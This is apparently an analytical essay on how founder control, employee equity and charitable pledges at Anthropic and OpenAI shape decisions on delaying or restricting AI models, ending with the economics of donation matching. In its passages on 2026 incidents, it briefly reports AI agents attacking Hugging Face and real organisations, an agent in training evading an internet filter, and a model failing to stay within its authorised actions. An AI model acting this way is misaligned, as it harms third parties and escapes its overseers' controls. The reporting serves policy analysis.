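| Electing four directors | The trust, with an extra approval for one seat | None for the trustees |
| Electing three directors | All voting shareholders, but the founders have a majority | About $20 billion for each founder |
| Dismissing the chief executive | The board | From nothing to about $20 billion |
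| Approving a merger or another matter put to shareholders | All voting shareholders, but the founders have a majority | About $20 billion for each founder |

According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the directors chosen by the trust lost their one-seat majority in May 2026, when one of them resigned, and his seat was still empty in October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter at the time, Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. For about five months, then, the trust's directors couldn't have outvoted the other three on a disputed release if he wanted to go ahead.

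The founders are also somewhat involved in choosing who supervises them. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the trustees must notify the board's nominating and governance committee, which includes Daniela Amodei, before they appoint a new trustee. This notice would give her time to argue against someone she thought unsuitable, though not a veto.

### Overruling the trust

According to thezvi's lengthy review of the prospectus, the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. Employees would take part through their Class E shares, which thezvi says they receive almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. An engineer with $50 million of stock and no pledge would therefore have little or no say, while a colleague who had pledged $5 million would have some.

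How much this weakens the trust depends partly on the share of employee votes needed. The founders would have to persuade almost everyone who had pledged stock if the threshold were nine-tenths, but if it were half, they might gather enough support in a weekend, as OpenAI's staff did. It also depends on whether they could only change the trust's long-term powers or could quickly reverse a particular choice of directors.

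thezvi's interpretation is the main evidence for this power, and it would be a significant change from the earlier rules. When loops examined the charter shortly before the listing, it had no provision for other shareholders to override the trust. Turning the trust's special share into ordinary stock required the trust's own consent, as well as large majorities of several classes of shareholders. loops suspected that any way of dissolving the trust was in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

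Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. Critics worried that Amazon and Google might buy enough stock to do this and put profit first. Amazon now owns 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, Zinner reported, but their Class N shares have no vote on general matters. If thezvi is right, Anthropic's founders and staff are now the people best placed to overrule the trust.

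There is a reasonable case for letting employees who hold shares overrule the trustees. Trustees can make mistakes, and they know much less about the models than the people who build them. If they chose directors who dismissed a careful chief executive for a bad reason, employees who understood the danger might be the only people able to reverse the decision. But the employees would also be voting on their own wealth, because a fight over the chief executive could lower the share price. Giving more votes to people who have pledged more to charity may reduce this conflict of interest, although many of them will have kept a large amount for themselves.

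### Protection from shareholders

Anthropic argues that founder control frees the company to put safety before profit. It warned investors that its structure could lead to decisions "that may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The structure would also make it harder for outsiders to force an unwanted merger or remove directors.

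Suppose the founders want to delay a model for three months and a large investment fund objects. At most listed companies, the fund could look for allies and try to replace some directors at the next annual meeting. At Anthropic, the fund would lose that vote and could not remove the founders, even if the share price fell and every other Class A shareholder outside the founders' group supported it.

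Separating votes from ownership could also help Anthropic's founders reduce their conflict of interest. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through shares with ten votes each, so he would lose control if he sold enough of them. An Anthropic founder would keep the same vote after giving away 98% of his stock, so he wouldn't need a $20 billion stake to protect the mission.

Until the founders give the money away, though, some of the people with the most to lose from caution have a majority of the general vote. Anthropic acknowledged in the prospectus that the founders' interests may differ from those of other shareholders, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*. Their interests may also differ from the public's. A delay would hurt a fund with 1% of its money in Anthropic much less than a founder with nearly all their wealth in it, so removing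 the fund's influence doesn't necessarily make the company less sensitive to its share price.

Suppose the founders want to release the model and the trust's four directors want to wait. The directors can win the vote four to three, and the founders can't use their Class F share to remove them. But the founders run the company, and their staff carry out the tests and write the reports that the directors rely on. Any of them could threaten to resign. The founders could also try to overrule the trust with the employees' help, if thezvi has interpreted the filing correctly. OpenAI's directors had a four-to-two majority and still lost their dispute within five days.

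Anthropic's structure therefore gives much more protection to a delay the founders want than to one they oppose. How much that matters depends on whether the founders, with so much at stake, will keep wanting delays when the danger is uncertain and the loss from delaying is obvious. If they do, their control gives Anthropic a real advantage over a company that has to satisfy investors every quarter. If their judgement slips, the four trust-appointed directors are the main check on them inside the company.

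Suppliers could still pressure an AI company without holding any votes. Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board in 2023, but it could offer the staff jobs and computers. Google and Amazon sell Anthropic much of the computing power it needs, and some of its suppliers also have rights under financing contracts. Zinner noted that these rights are not evidence that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

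The founders' control can end, though it has no fixed end date. If fewer than three of them remain in the group for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the Class F and Class E shares disappear without compensation, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The trust would keep its right to elect most of the board and would no longer face a controlling group of founders. This did not reassure thezvi much, because he thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Employees would lose their special votes at the same time, but they could still threaten to leave.

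## How safety researchers and leaders with equity have acted when caution was costly

Directors who vote on a disputed release depend on what the company's safety researchers tell them. Those researchers usually own the same stock as the colleagues whose work they judge, so a warning that delays a product can reduce the researchers' wealth.

### What safety researchers judge

Before a release, safety researchers run capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a computer network. They or their colleagues then write a risk report on what the tests found, how well the safeguards work and how much danger remains. Senior safety staff advise executives on whether to release the model, delay it or limit who can use it.

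Each step leaves room for judgement. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous hacking task in 2% of attempts. A tester who lets it try ten times has an 18% chance of seeing a success, while one who lets it try a hundred times has an 87% chance. She could defend either number of attempts, so a slight preference for good news could change the result without any dishonesty. She also decides which tools the model gets and whether a near miss counts as a success.

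Safety staff worried about incentives well before the recent listings. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) describes a study for the US State Department based on conversations with more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. Jeremie Harris, who co-wrote the study, said that the people who followed the risks most closely were often the most concerned, and that some worried about how managers' incentives affected decisions. Many hesitated to go public because they expected to lose their influence over later decisions. Harris and his co-authors chose which anonymous comments to publish, so the study doesn't show how common these views were, but it does show that at least some insiders with a financial interest in their company remained alarmed.

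### What researchers with equity say

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had spent about seven years at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help write the principles behind Claude's character. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith 2025), he gave a double-digit probability that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's future. He also wrote that no developer had an adequate plan for making superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) safe enough. He took the job because he thought that he might do the most good there and that Anthropic probably helps the world more than it harms it.

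A reader asked Carlsmith why he was comfortable taking equity when his work might lead him to conclude that further training was unsafe. He agreed that the conflict of interest was real, and wrote that equity could bias a person's assessment of the danger or make her best choice differ from the best choice for the world. Equity is a large part of total pay at AI companies, so a safety researcher who refused it would earn far less than colleagues on other teams.

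He decided to accept the equity for now and reconsider if his role or the wider situation changed. He wanted to be able to donate the money, but he also considered his own security and freedom, helping his family and possibly having children. He planned to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see the stock lose its value. This should reduce the pressure on him, but he still has to notice whether the equity has started to affect his judgement, and the advisers in the E-Settle experiments were poor at noticing such effects in themselves.

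Carlsmith also negotiated his freedom to write. Anthropic must approve what he publishes about his own work there, but he can write about AI in general as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He said he would have a strong reason to leave if the job kept him from writing what he wanted.

Another Anthropic employee replied in the same discussion that equity hardly affected their decisions. They had argued internally for commercially costly measures and couldn't recall ever thinking about their shares while doing so. They thought their colleagues' opinions, a secure high-status job and the appeal of being an insider biased them much more. This matches the experiments in which loyalty seemed to matter more than pay. But one employee's introspection is weak evidence, and they acknowledged that outsiders had no reason to be convinced.

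Equity might help a safety researcher persuade her colleagues. One reader suggested that she could tell them a delay would cost her money too. But her equity would make her less persuasive to people outside the company, because many already dismiss warnings about extinction as marketing.

Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, and was exposed to the company's equity through her. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, Karnofsky (2024) wrote that the policies he advocated would almost always reduce the value of that equity, if they affected it at all. He still called his conflict of interest significant and said it wasn't going away. He explained that getting rid of the equity was his wife's decision, and that he would still be married to the company's president if she did. His advocacy is evidence that he wasn't simply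 protecting the stock, but nobody can tell how hard he would have pushed without any connection to it.

### How a company can become less cautious than its staff

A company can take risks that most of its employees would reject, even if their equity doesn't change any of their opinions. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* gives the example of a company that must choose between a 10% chance of destroying the world and a certain loss of 20% of its market share. If only its finances mattered, the company would take the gamble, because extinction is no worse for it financially than bankruptcy. The essay then discusses how this could happen even if every employee would prefer to lose the market share.

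Hiring is the simplest way a company can end up with less worried staff without anyone taking a bribe or changing their mind. For example, ten equally able researchers might put the chance that a company causes a catastrophe at 2%, 4%, 6% and so on up to 20%, an average of 11%. If those who think it is 10% or more refuse to work there, the four who accept a job have an average estimate of 5%. If the company then promotes the two least inclined to stop for extra tests, and they are also the two least worried, the average among its managers is 3%.

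An OpenAI employee who posts as leogao replied to the essay, saying that this kind of selection was "very real" at OpenAI. Many people who worried about extinction refused to join, and those who cared a lot often became stressed and left. The employee also said that people got more resources for work that was obviously useful to the company. Safety research got a big boost if it improved a model's capabilities or prevented an embarrassing failure in a current product, which puts work on more distant dangers at a disadvantage.

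The essay also suggests that a company could overcome dissent by replacing dissenters. An engineer who refused to work on a launch would lose her job and someone else would do the work, so refusing makes little sense unless her colleagues refuse too. However, Leogao saw little of this. He knew of only one person whom OpenAI had arguably fired for acting on beliefs about extinction, and the circumstances were complicated. Most worried staff had left because they felt unhappy or sidelined. This is one employee's impression, but it suggests that hiring and voluntary departures matter more than punishment.

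Equity can strengthen this selection because optimists value it more. Suppose two researchers receive the same job offer, which includes $1 million in stock. One expects the stock to triple and values it at $3 million. The other expects a serious accident to bring strict regulation and halve the share price, so she values it at $500,000. The optimist is more likely to accept, whereas both would value a cash payment equally.

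*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic drew most of its early employees from the community of researchers and policy specialists concerned about AI safety. *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei still says he wants recruits who care about more than money, and that he asks them to explain their decision to the rival companies they turned down.

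But Anthropic has grown so fast that we may no longer be able to infer much about its staff from this early selection. Former employees told Nolan that the company had at times struggled to keep its safety culture. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimated that the median employee had been there for about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). If he is right, about half the staff arrived after February 2026, when Anthropic weakened its promise to pause dangerous development.

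Hiring worried people also doesn't guarantee that they will keep objecting. Vendrov (2026), in *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, recalled that as a junior employee in late 2022 he doubted that the company was doing what mattered. He found his colleagues brilliant and couldn't win any of the arguments, so he "swallowed" his doubts and told himself to work harder. His account is a recollection of a few months in one job, but it shows how someone could stop objecting without thinking about money.

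Worried employees may also stay in their jobs because they believe their company makes the world safer by remaining in the race. One reader of the essay was troubled that people at so many AI companies believed this, since they can't all be working for a company that is more careful than its competitors.

### What the decisions of 2026 cost shareholders

Decisions to give up money for safety should be the best test of whether equity makes people reckless. The table gives rough estimates of how five decisions in 2026 might have financially affected an employee with $10 million in her company's stock. Nobody has measured these effects, so the assumptions are invented. For decisions that delayed profits, the calculation uses a required return of 10% a year.

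| Decision | Assumption | Effect on $10 million of stock |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February: Anthropic drops its unconditional pause commitment | The commitment had a 10% chance of causing a pause that would cut the share price by 20% | Gain of $200,000 |
| April to June: Anthropic restricts its Mythos model | All profits arrive two months later | Loss of $160,000 |
| July: an employee signs the "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Her signature adds 0.01 percentage points to the chance of a slowdown that would cut the share price by 20% | Loss of $200 |
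| August: OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks | All profits arrive two weeks later | Loss of $37,000 |
| September: OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | The delay and lost customers cut the share price by 5% | Loss of $500,000 |

### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets its rules for handling more dangerous models, used to commit the company to pausing development unilaterally if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic removed that commitment in February, as Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* recounts. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

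We would expect this if equity made leaders less willing to accept costly caution. The founders owned billions of dollars in stock, and investors put $30 billion into Anthropic that same month. The old promise could have forced the company to stop while competitors took its customers.

However, a leader with no shares might have made the same change if she thought competitors would carry on regardless. A pause does the most good when the company has a lead, because it can then spend the extra time on safety without falling behind. That is also when a pause costs shareholders the least, so the new condition fits both a safety motive and a financial one.

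People who are very worried about AI have reasoned similarly. In an interview quoted in the discussion of Carlsmith's post, Karnofsky said that if it was unclear whether a model was dangerous, his decision to pause would depend on whether pausing would persuade governments and other companies to act, or whether they would laugh at it and continue the race. Carlsmith wrote, before the policy changed, that Anthropic shouldn't necessarily shut down on its own, but that a time might come when it should drop out of the race. He wished he were more confident that it would do so despite the commercial pressure.

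Both men had or expected to have a financial interest in Anthropic, so their agreement doesn't settle whether the reasoning is sound. The policy change is evidence that Anthropic became less willing to accept a large competitive loss, but it doesn't show whether personal wealth, competition or a sincere change of mind was responsible.

### Restricting Mythos

Two months later Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos after tests showed that the model could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in major operating systems and web browsers. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards, for general use. Mythos remained available only to selected partners, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

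Anthropic gave up sales by delaying a model while its staff held large amounts of stock. Stavros Gadinis, who directs a business law centre at Berkeley, told NPR that agreement between the founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust had helped them delay it, but that they had felt they were "leading the pack" at the time. A company that expects to keep its lead loses less by waiting.

The restriction may also have helped the share price. Announcing that a model is too dangerous to sell shows investors how capable it is. That April, investors were offering to fund Anthropic at more than twice its recent valuation, though fast-growing revenue could also explain those offers. If Anthropic had released the model and criminals had used it to attack banks or hospitals, the company would also have faced lawsuits and regulation, so shareholders could have wanted the delay for purely financial reasons.

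Anthropic seemed less cautious about Fable 5. Semafor's *Anthropic's conflict with Washington complicates its IPO* reported that the company dismissed White House concerns that people could bypass the model's safeguards. The government later imposed export controls on one of Anthropic's most powerful models. Anthropic may have honestly thought its safeguards were good enough, but its approaching listing also gave it a strong financial reason to think so.

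The same article said that most of Anthropic's disputes with the White House had improved its reputation with the engineers it wanted to hire. One of these was its refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons. Refusing a powerful customer costs money at first, but it can benefit shareholders later if it attracts better engineers. We therefore can't assume that a principled decision went against shareholders' interests just because it lost the company a contract.

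### The staff letter

In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". This is evidence that equity doesn't silence everyone, especially since many AI employees could expect to lose money if the whole industry slowed down.

But signing cost each of them very little. By the estimate in the table, the money would matter to an employee with $10 million of stock only if she expected her signature to make much more difference. An industry-wide slowdown would also hold back her company's competitors, so it should hurt her shares less than a pause by her company alone. Signing the letter is therefore weaker evidence that a person is willing to lose money than delaying her own company's next release would be.

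The number of signatures is also hard to interpret. Even if all the signatories had worked at Anthropic, they would have been only about a fifth of its present staff. About nine in ten OpenAI employees signed the 2023 letter demanding that the board resign. The difference fits the claim that people are more willing to act when it protects their wealth than when it reduces it, though OpenAI's staff had other reasons to sign.

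To learn more from the July letter, we would need to know how much equity the signatories held compared with colleagues who didn't sign. If the signatories held less, equity might have discouraged people from signing, or newer employees with less equity might have been more worried.

### Training pauses after the hacking incidents

On 20 July OpenAI found that a group of its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reported that OpenAI then imposed a two-week pause on some of the training meant to prepare its latest models for release. OpenAI later said it had also kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August.

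Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. On 31 August the company said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

These pauses show that companies whose staff hold equity will sometimes stop work to fix a safety problem. The cost was probably modest. OpenAI was worth $852 billion in its August share sale, so receiving all its profits two weeks later would have reduced its value by about $3 billion. The actual loss could have been smaller because OpenAI could keep selling its existing models, or larger if competitors used the time to win its customers.

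Shareholders also had good reasons to want the pauses. It was publicly known that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and a second attack could have led to lawsuits, new regulation and lost customers. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation in September, according to Axios, and California sued OpenAI over the incident in November, according to an NPR headline. Equity gives staff a reason to prevent smaller, traceable accidents like this one, so we can learn little from the pauses about how staff would handle a catastrophic danger that isn't yet apparent.

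OpenAI went further after another incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got around an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The company said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, Press Trust of India reported. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. Either way, OpenAI had already been publicly embarrassed and had reason to fear more embarrassment.

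### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI made a more expensive decision later that month. Reuters reported on 28 September, citing The Wall Street Journal, that the company was shelving the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

If this reduced OpenAI's value by 5%, its president, Greg Brockman, lost about $1.5 billion on paper. The day after the Reuters report, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was also trying to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Executives who cared only about the next valuation would have had a strong reason to release the model or keep quiet about its faults.

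According to NPR, Altman had said in September that OpenAI was delaying its listing. The Mint column *How Amodei's stubbornness may become a liability for Anthropic* attributed the delay to financial and security concerns. With no listing due that autumn, OpenAI had less reason to rush the model's release. The company may also have delayed the listing partly because of problems with its models' behavior, in which case the same problems contributed to both decisions.

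A purely selfish shareholder could still have supported shelving the model. Suppose releasing it would have raised OpenAI's value by 5%, but another serious hacking incident would have cut it by 30%. She would then favor release only if she thought the chance of an incident was below 5 / (5 + 30), or about 14%. OpenAI's agents had already caused several incidents that year, so she could easily have thought the risk was higher. Business customers also have little use for an agent that ignores its instructions.

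Investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion that November, up from $852 billion in August. Shelving the model evidently didn't ruin the company, though we don't know what the valuation would have been if OpenAI had released it. This is the strongest 2026 case against the claim that people with equity will release whatever they can sell. But the fault had already appeared in tests, so the case doesn't show what they would do if the evidence were ambiguous.

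### Amodei's pledge and the critics

In his listing-day statement, Amodei promised not to bend to business pressure and said that Anthropic would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as it took to be confident that they were safe and would remain under human control. He added that the company's stronger finances only increased its resolve, according to Hindustan Times.

Anthropic can afford a three-month delay, though its shareholders could still lose a great deal. thezvi put its cash and short-term investments at $131 billion before it listed its shares, and the listing and a private share sale then added more than $100 billion. The company has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing. If $80 billion of that fell due each year, it could pay those bills for almost three years with no revenue.

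A promise made in advance also makes a later delay less damaging to the company. Investors who know that Anthropic may hold back a model can allow for this in the price they pay, so they should be less shocked by a delay and would find it harder to claim that the company misled them. However, Amodei didn't say what test result would lead to a delay or how long it might last, so the company could still release a model quickly and say it had enough confidence.

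Amodei also told CNBC that Anthropic had been driving at 60 miles an hour and could now go at 200, but might choose to go at only 90 while it worked out how to do so safely. In his analogy, the company would still be speeding up, but by less than it could. The independent evaluator METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026).

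thezvi read the prospectus as saying that Anthropic would accept independent evaluators on its own but would slow development only together with the rest of the industry. An agreement of this kind would protect the company's position relative to its competitors. thezvi also concluded that using AI to build better AI was the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that the company expected to lose to its rivals without it. Caution about this would therefore cost shareholders much more than the short pauses of 2026 did.

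The day before the listing, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a statement called "MisAnthropic". Its signatories, including the Nobel laureate economist Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, said that Anthropic was not a safe AI company. The group pointed to the weaker pause commitment and alleged that Anthropic had tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York while publicly supporting stronger oversight, Mint reported. Some signatories have ties to the industry, including Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded Anthropic's competitor xAI.

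Other critics focused on the people who will have to keep the promise. An NDTV columnist argued in *Anthropic's Seven Billionaires Create A New Kind Of AI Hazard* that the founders have a huge financial interest in growth even if they sincerely believe in safety. She also worried about groupthink, because former employees had told her it was hard to contradict the company's view of existential risk. Jacob Coxon, who gave up his Anthropic stock when he resigned, told Mills that a company under pressure to race has to cut corners.

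Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, told NPR that the founders and employees might use their combined power over the trust in a dispute about delaying a model's release for a couple of months of extra tests. NPR reported that all seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders would have to approve dissolving the trust. If so, a single founder who agreed with the trustees could prevent the trust from being dissolved, even if the other six and most employees wanted to release the model.

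Anthropic's spokesperson told Nolan that the company was trying to show it could build AI carefully and still succeed commercially. The success of its listing after it restricted Mythos is evidence that it can. But if keeping the pledge ever means falling behind a competitor, that will be a much better test of whether wealth affects its leaders' decisions.

### Why nobody can isolate the effect of equity

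OpenAI under Altman shelved an important model, while Anthropic under Amodei weakened its pause commitment. This comparison can't show that Altman's lack of shares made the difference, because it covers only two companies and they differ in many ways. For example, OpenAI had just dealt with a major hacking attack by its own agents.

Companies publicise their pauses but rarely reveal that they considered a delay and rejected it, so looking at more announcements wouldn't show whether equity affects these decisions. Companies also don't publish how much equity each safety researcher holds or what she recommended before a release. Even with these records, someone simply comparing staff by equity could mistake the effects of experience for the effects of money, because staff with larger stakes tend to be more senior and to have joined earlier.

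Share prices don't easily solve this problem either, because a 5% fall after a delayed release might have nothing to do with the delay. Even a reliable estimate of what the delay cost shareholders wouldn't show what any employee would have decided without owning stock.

A better study could use differences in equity that employees didn't choose. Suppose Anthropic gave two safety researchers $1 million in stock each, one in February 2026 at $25.91 a share and the other in May at $58.90. At the offer price, the February recruit's stock would be worth $3.2 million and the May recruit's $1.4 million, though they do the same job. The study could compare many such pairs, allowing for the February recruits' extra experience.

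They would need to ask each person privately about the same evidence and reward accurate answers, as in the lawsuit experiments. For example, they could ask how likely outside testers are to get a new model to complete a particular attack. If February recruits consistently gave lower estimates than May recruits, and the gap appeared only after the share price rose, the extra wealth would be a likely cause.

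A better experiment would randomly assign new safety researchers to receive either stock or cash of equal value. Comparing their estimates would show whether equity biased their beliefs. Comparing the cash group with similar outsiders would suggest how much working at the company affected estimates, though people who want to work there may already differ from those who don't. Experimenters could also ask all participants whether to release the model at a stated level of risk, which would test whether equity changes choices when beliefs stay the same.

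The experiment would need about 64 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, a moderate effect. For a fifth of a standard deviation, it would need almost 400 in each group, which may be more safety researchers than a single company could recruit. It could also reward accuracy only on questions whose answers can be checked, such as whether testers broke a safeguard. Nobody can check whether a researcher was right to put the chance of extinction at 2% instead of 10%.

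## Whether pledging equity to charity removes the incentive

Joe Carlsmith accepted equity in Anthropic partly so that he could donate it. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its equity donation programme, and the seven founders have promised to give away most of their stock. Someone who gives her shares away can't spend them on herself, so she might find it easier to accept a costly delay. But she may also care that her chosen charity gets less if the share price falls.

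### The founders' pledge

Dario Amodei set out the founders' pledge in a January 2026 essay, arguing that people who grow rich from AI have a responsibility to deal with its economic effects (Sataua, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, 2026). Each founder promised 80% of their Anthropic equity. The total was worth $112 billion at the offer price (ABC News, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, 2026).

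Canelakes (2026) reported in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that Anthropic, in its prospectus, calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent and says they don't legally bind anyone. The founders have not decided when they will give or to whom. They could use ordinary charities, private foundations or donor-advised funds. A donor-advised fund is a charitable account to which a donor gives assets irrevocably while still advising on where the money goes.

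If Amodei gives away 80% of the shares he kept at the listing, he will have about 47 million left, worth $3.9 billion at the offer price. A 10% fall in the share price from that level would cost him $394 million and his charities almost $1.6 billion. Until he transfers the shares, he owns all of them and can change his mind. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", though he saw reasons to expect more urgency from people who made their money in AI.

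A donor can also keep the voting rights to shares that belong to a charity. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Amodei votes the shares of two charities.

### The staff match

When an employee donates vested shares, Anthropic adds three shares for each one donated if she has been there longer, and one if she is newer. Protos found in the plan documents that the one-to-one match applies to staff whose offer letters came on or after 17 May 2024. Joan, the invented engineer, joined before then and would presumably get three to one.

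An Anthropic employee who helps colleagues plan their donations wrote online that the match covers up to half of an early employee's equity and up to a quarter of a later one's. The employee also described their own pledge as legally binding. Staff pledges therefore seem firmer than the founders', though terms may vary between employees. But UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* cautioned that the final amount depends on whether staff keep their promises.

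Anthropic reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges that staff made before 30 September, UA.News reported. Staff would have pledged about 183 million shares of their own if all pledges were matched three to one, or 550 million if all were matched one to one. TechCrunch estimated staff pledges at $23 billion, or about 242 million shares at about $95 each. That would mean most of the pledges by value came from early employees, who received the three-to-one match.

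Little of this stock seems to have reached charities by the listing. Anthropic matched the shares that employees donated in August with about 28 million of its own, according to Protos. That is roughly a twentieth of the number it had reserved. For many employees, the lock-up restricts most gifts as well as sales until spring 2027.

Other shareholders pay for the match because the extra shares dilute theirs. Weinberg pointed out this cost in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* before the listing. The reserved shares equal about 3% of the company, so even an employee who donates nothing helps pay to match her colleagues' gifts.

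### The Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic announced its Public Benefit Fund on 18 October 2026. The fund received 846.8 million shares, 5% of the company, worth about $70 billion at the offer price. *Investing in the public benefit* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company might use the money for large donations to nonprofits or for payments to particular groups of people, such as workers who lose out because of AI. The company ruled out spending any of this equity on lobbying or political giving.

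The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, rather than an independent charity. Employees have no personal claim on its shares. By the time of the listing, Anthropic had not published the fund's governance rules or a timetable for giving, so outsiders couldn't tell who would choose the recipients or how hard it would be to change the plan.

The board may, but doesn't have to, give the fund another 2% of the company for every 50% rise in value above a baseline, which TechCrunch reported was the $83 offer price. The first increase would then become possible at $124.50. Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* noted in October that the company had not said whether the fund's stake would have a ceiling.

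These terms make the fund behave a little like a stock option. If the share price rose by half and the board added the 2%, the fund would grow from $70 billion to about $148 billion. If the price fell by half, the fund would shrink to $35 billion. A gamble with equal chances of these outcomes would raise the fund's average value to $91 billion but leave the average value of an ordinary share unchanged. A director who cares a great deal about the fund's work could therefore see some merit in a risky strategy, even if she owns no stock.

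### What a donor still has at stake

Suppose an early employee has $10 million in stock and donates half of it. She keeps $5 million. Anthropic adds $15 million to her $5 million gift, so she directs $20 million to charity. The table compares her with a newer colleague who donates a quarter of the same $10 million and with one who donates nothing.

| Employee with $10 million in stock | Keeps | Directs to charity | Private loss if the price falls 10% | Charitable loss if the price falls 10% |
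| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Donates nothing | $10 million | $0 | $1 million | $0 |
| Newer, donates a quarter, one-to-one match | $7.5 million | $5 million | $750,000 | $500,000 |
| Early, donates half, three-to-one match | $5 million | $20 million | $500,000 | $2 million |

The charitable losses occur only if the charities still hold the stock, or if the employee has pledged it but not yet handed it over, because a later fall in the share price doesn't affect a charity that has already sold. Canelakes noted that donor-advised funds have no annual payout requirement, so the money can stay in one for years. During that time, it depends on Anthropic's share price only to the extent that the fund still holds the shares.

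Donating halves the early employee's private loss, but she now directs so much charitable money that the total loss is 2.5 times what it would have been. If she cares about a dollar for charity half as much as a dollar of her own, the fall feels to her like a loss of $1.5 million, compared with $1 million without the donation. Donating reduces her total stake only if she values a charitable dollar at less than 25 cents.

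But someone who valued a dollar going to charity at less than 25 cents would have had little reason to join the programme, because she would be giving up $1 to direct $4 to charity. She might still join for the tax relief or because her colleagues expected it. For people who donate mainly because they care about the causes, the match probably makes the share price matter more to them than before. The same is true of the newer employee, whose break-even point is 50 cents because her $1 becomes only $2.

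The match can also make it harder to resign. If Joan plans to donate half of the 25,000 options that vest in January 2027, losing them by leaving in November would cost her about $1 million and her charities about $4 million. She might stay two more months in a job she has come to doubt in order to fund malaria research.

### How much pledging protects a donor's judgement

Defenders of pledges can point out that people are most likely to fool themselves about things they want for themselves, and an employee who has given away half her stock won't spend that half on herself. The Anthropic employee who told Carlsmith's readers that equity hardly affected their decisions had also pledged half of theirs, and said the choice had felt easy. They reasoned that the company's effect on the world outweighs their own wealth by far more than the donation did. It would be odd for someone who readily gives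 half her shares to charity to endanger the world to protect the other half.

This is a good argument about character, but giving money away reduces a person's private incentive less than one might expect. If all of an employee's wealth is in Anthropic stock and her utility is logarithmic in wealth, a 10% fall in the stock hurts her as much after she donates half her shares as it would have before. With a curvature of 2, the fall would hurt her twice as much after the donation.

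If she also had $20 million in investments unrelated to AI, giving away half of her $10 million in stock would reduce the effect of the fall on her by about 40% under logarithmic utility. A pledge therefore does more to protect the judgement of someone who is already financially secure than that of someone whose wealth is all in the stock.

The same employee conceded that money pledged to charity is still a source of bias, but argued that their own shares added very little to it because colleagues had pledged vastly more to similar causes. TechCrunch's estimates support this argument. Staff pledges and the company match came to about $76 billion at $95 a share, so a 10% fall in the share price would cost charities $7.6 billion. An early employee who directs $20 million would account for only $2 million of that loss.

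If this is right, an employee who refused all equity could still have almost as strong a charitable reason to want Anthropic to succeed. The argument was meant to show that one person's equity is harmless, but it also implies that the shared interest could bias nearly everyone at the company who supports the same causes, including a safety tester who owns no equity. It could also bias someone outside the company who runs one of those charities.

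### A donor who cares a great deal

For a founder, most of the temptation may come from the money he plans to give away. If he gave $16 billion to a charity that distributes malaria nets, a second $16 billion could save almost as many lives as the first, provided the charity found enough people who still needed nets. He can therefore still be motivated to increase his wealth after he has stopped wanting anything for himself.

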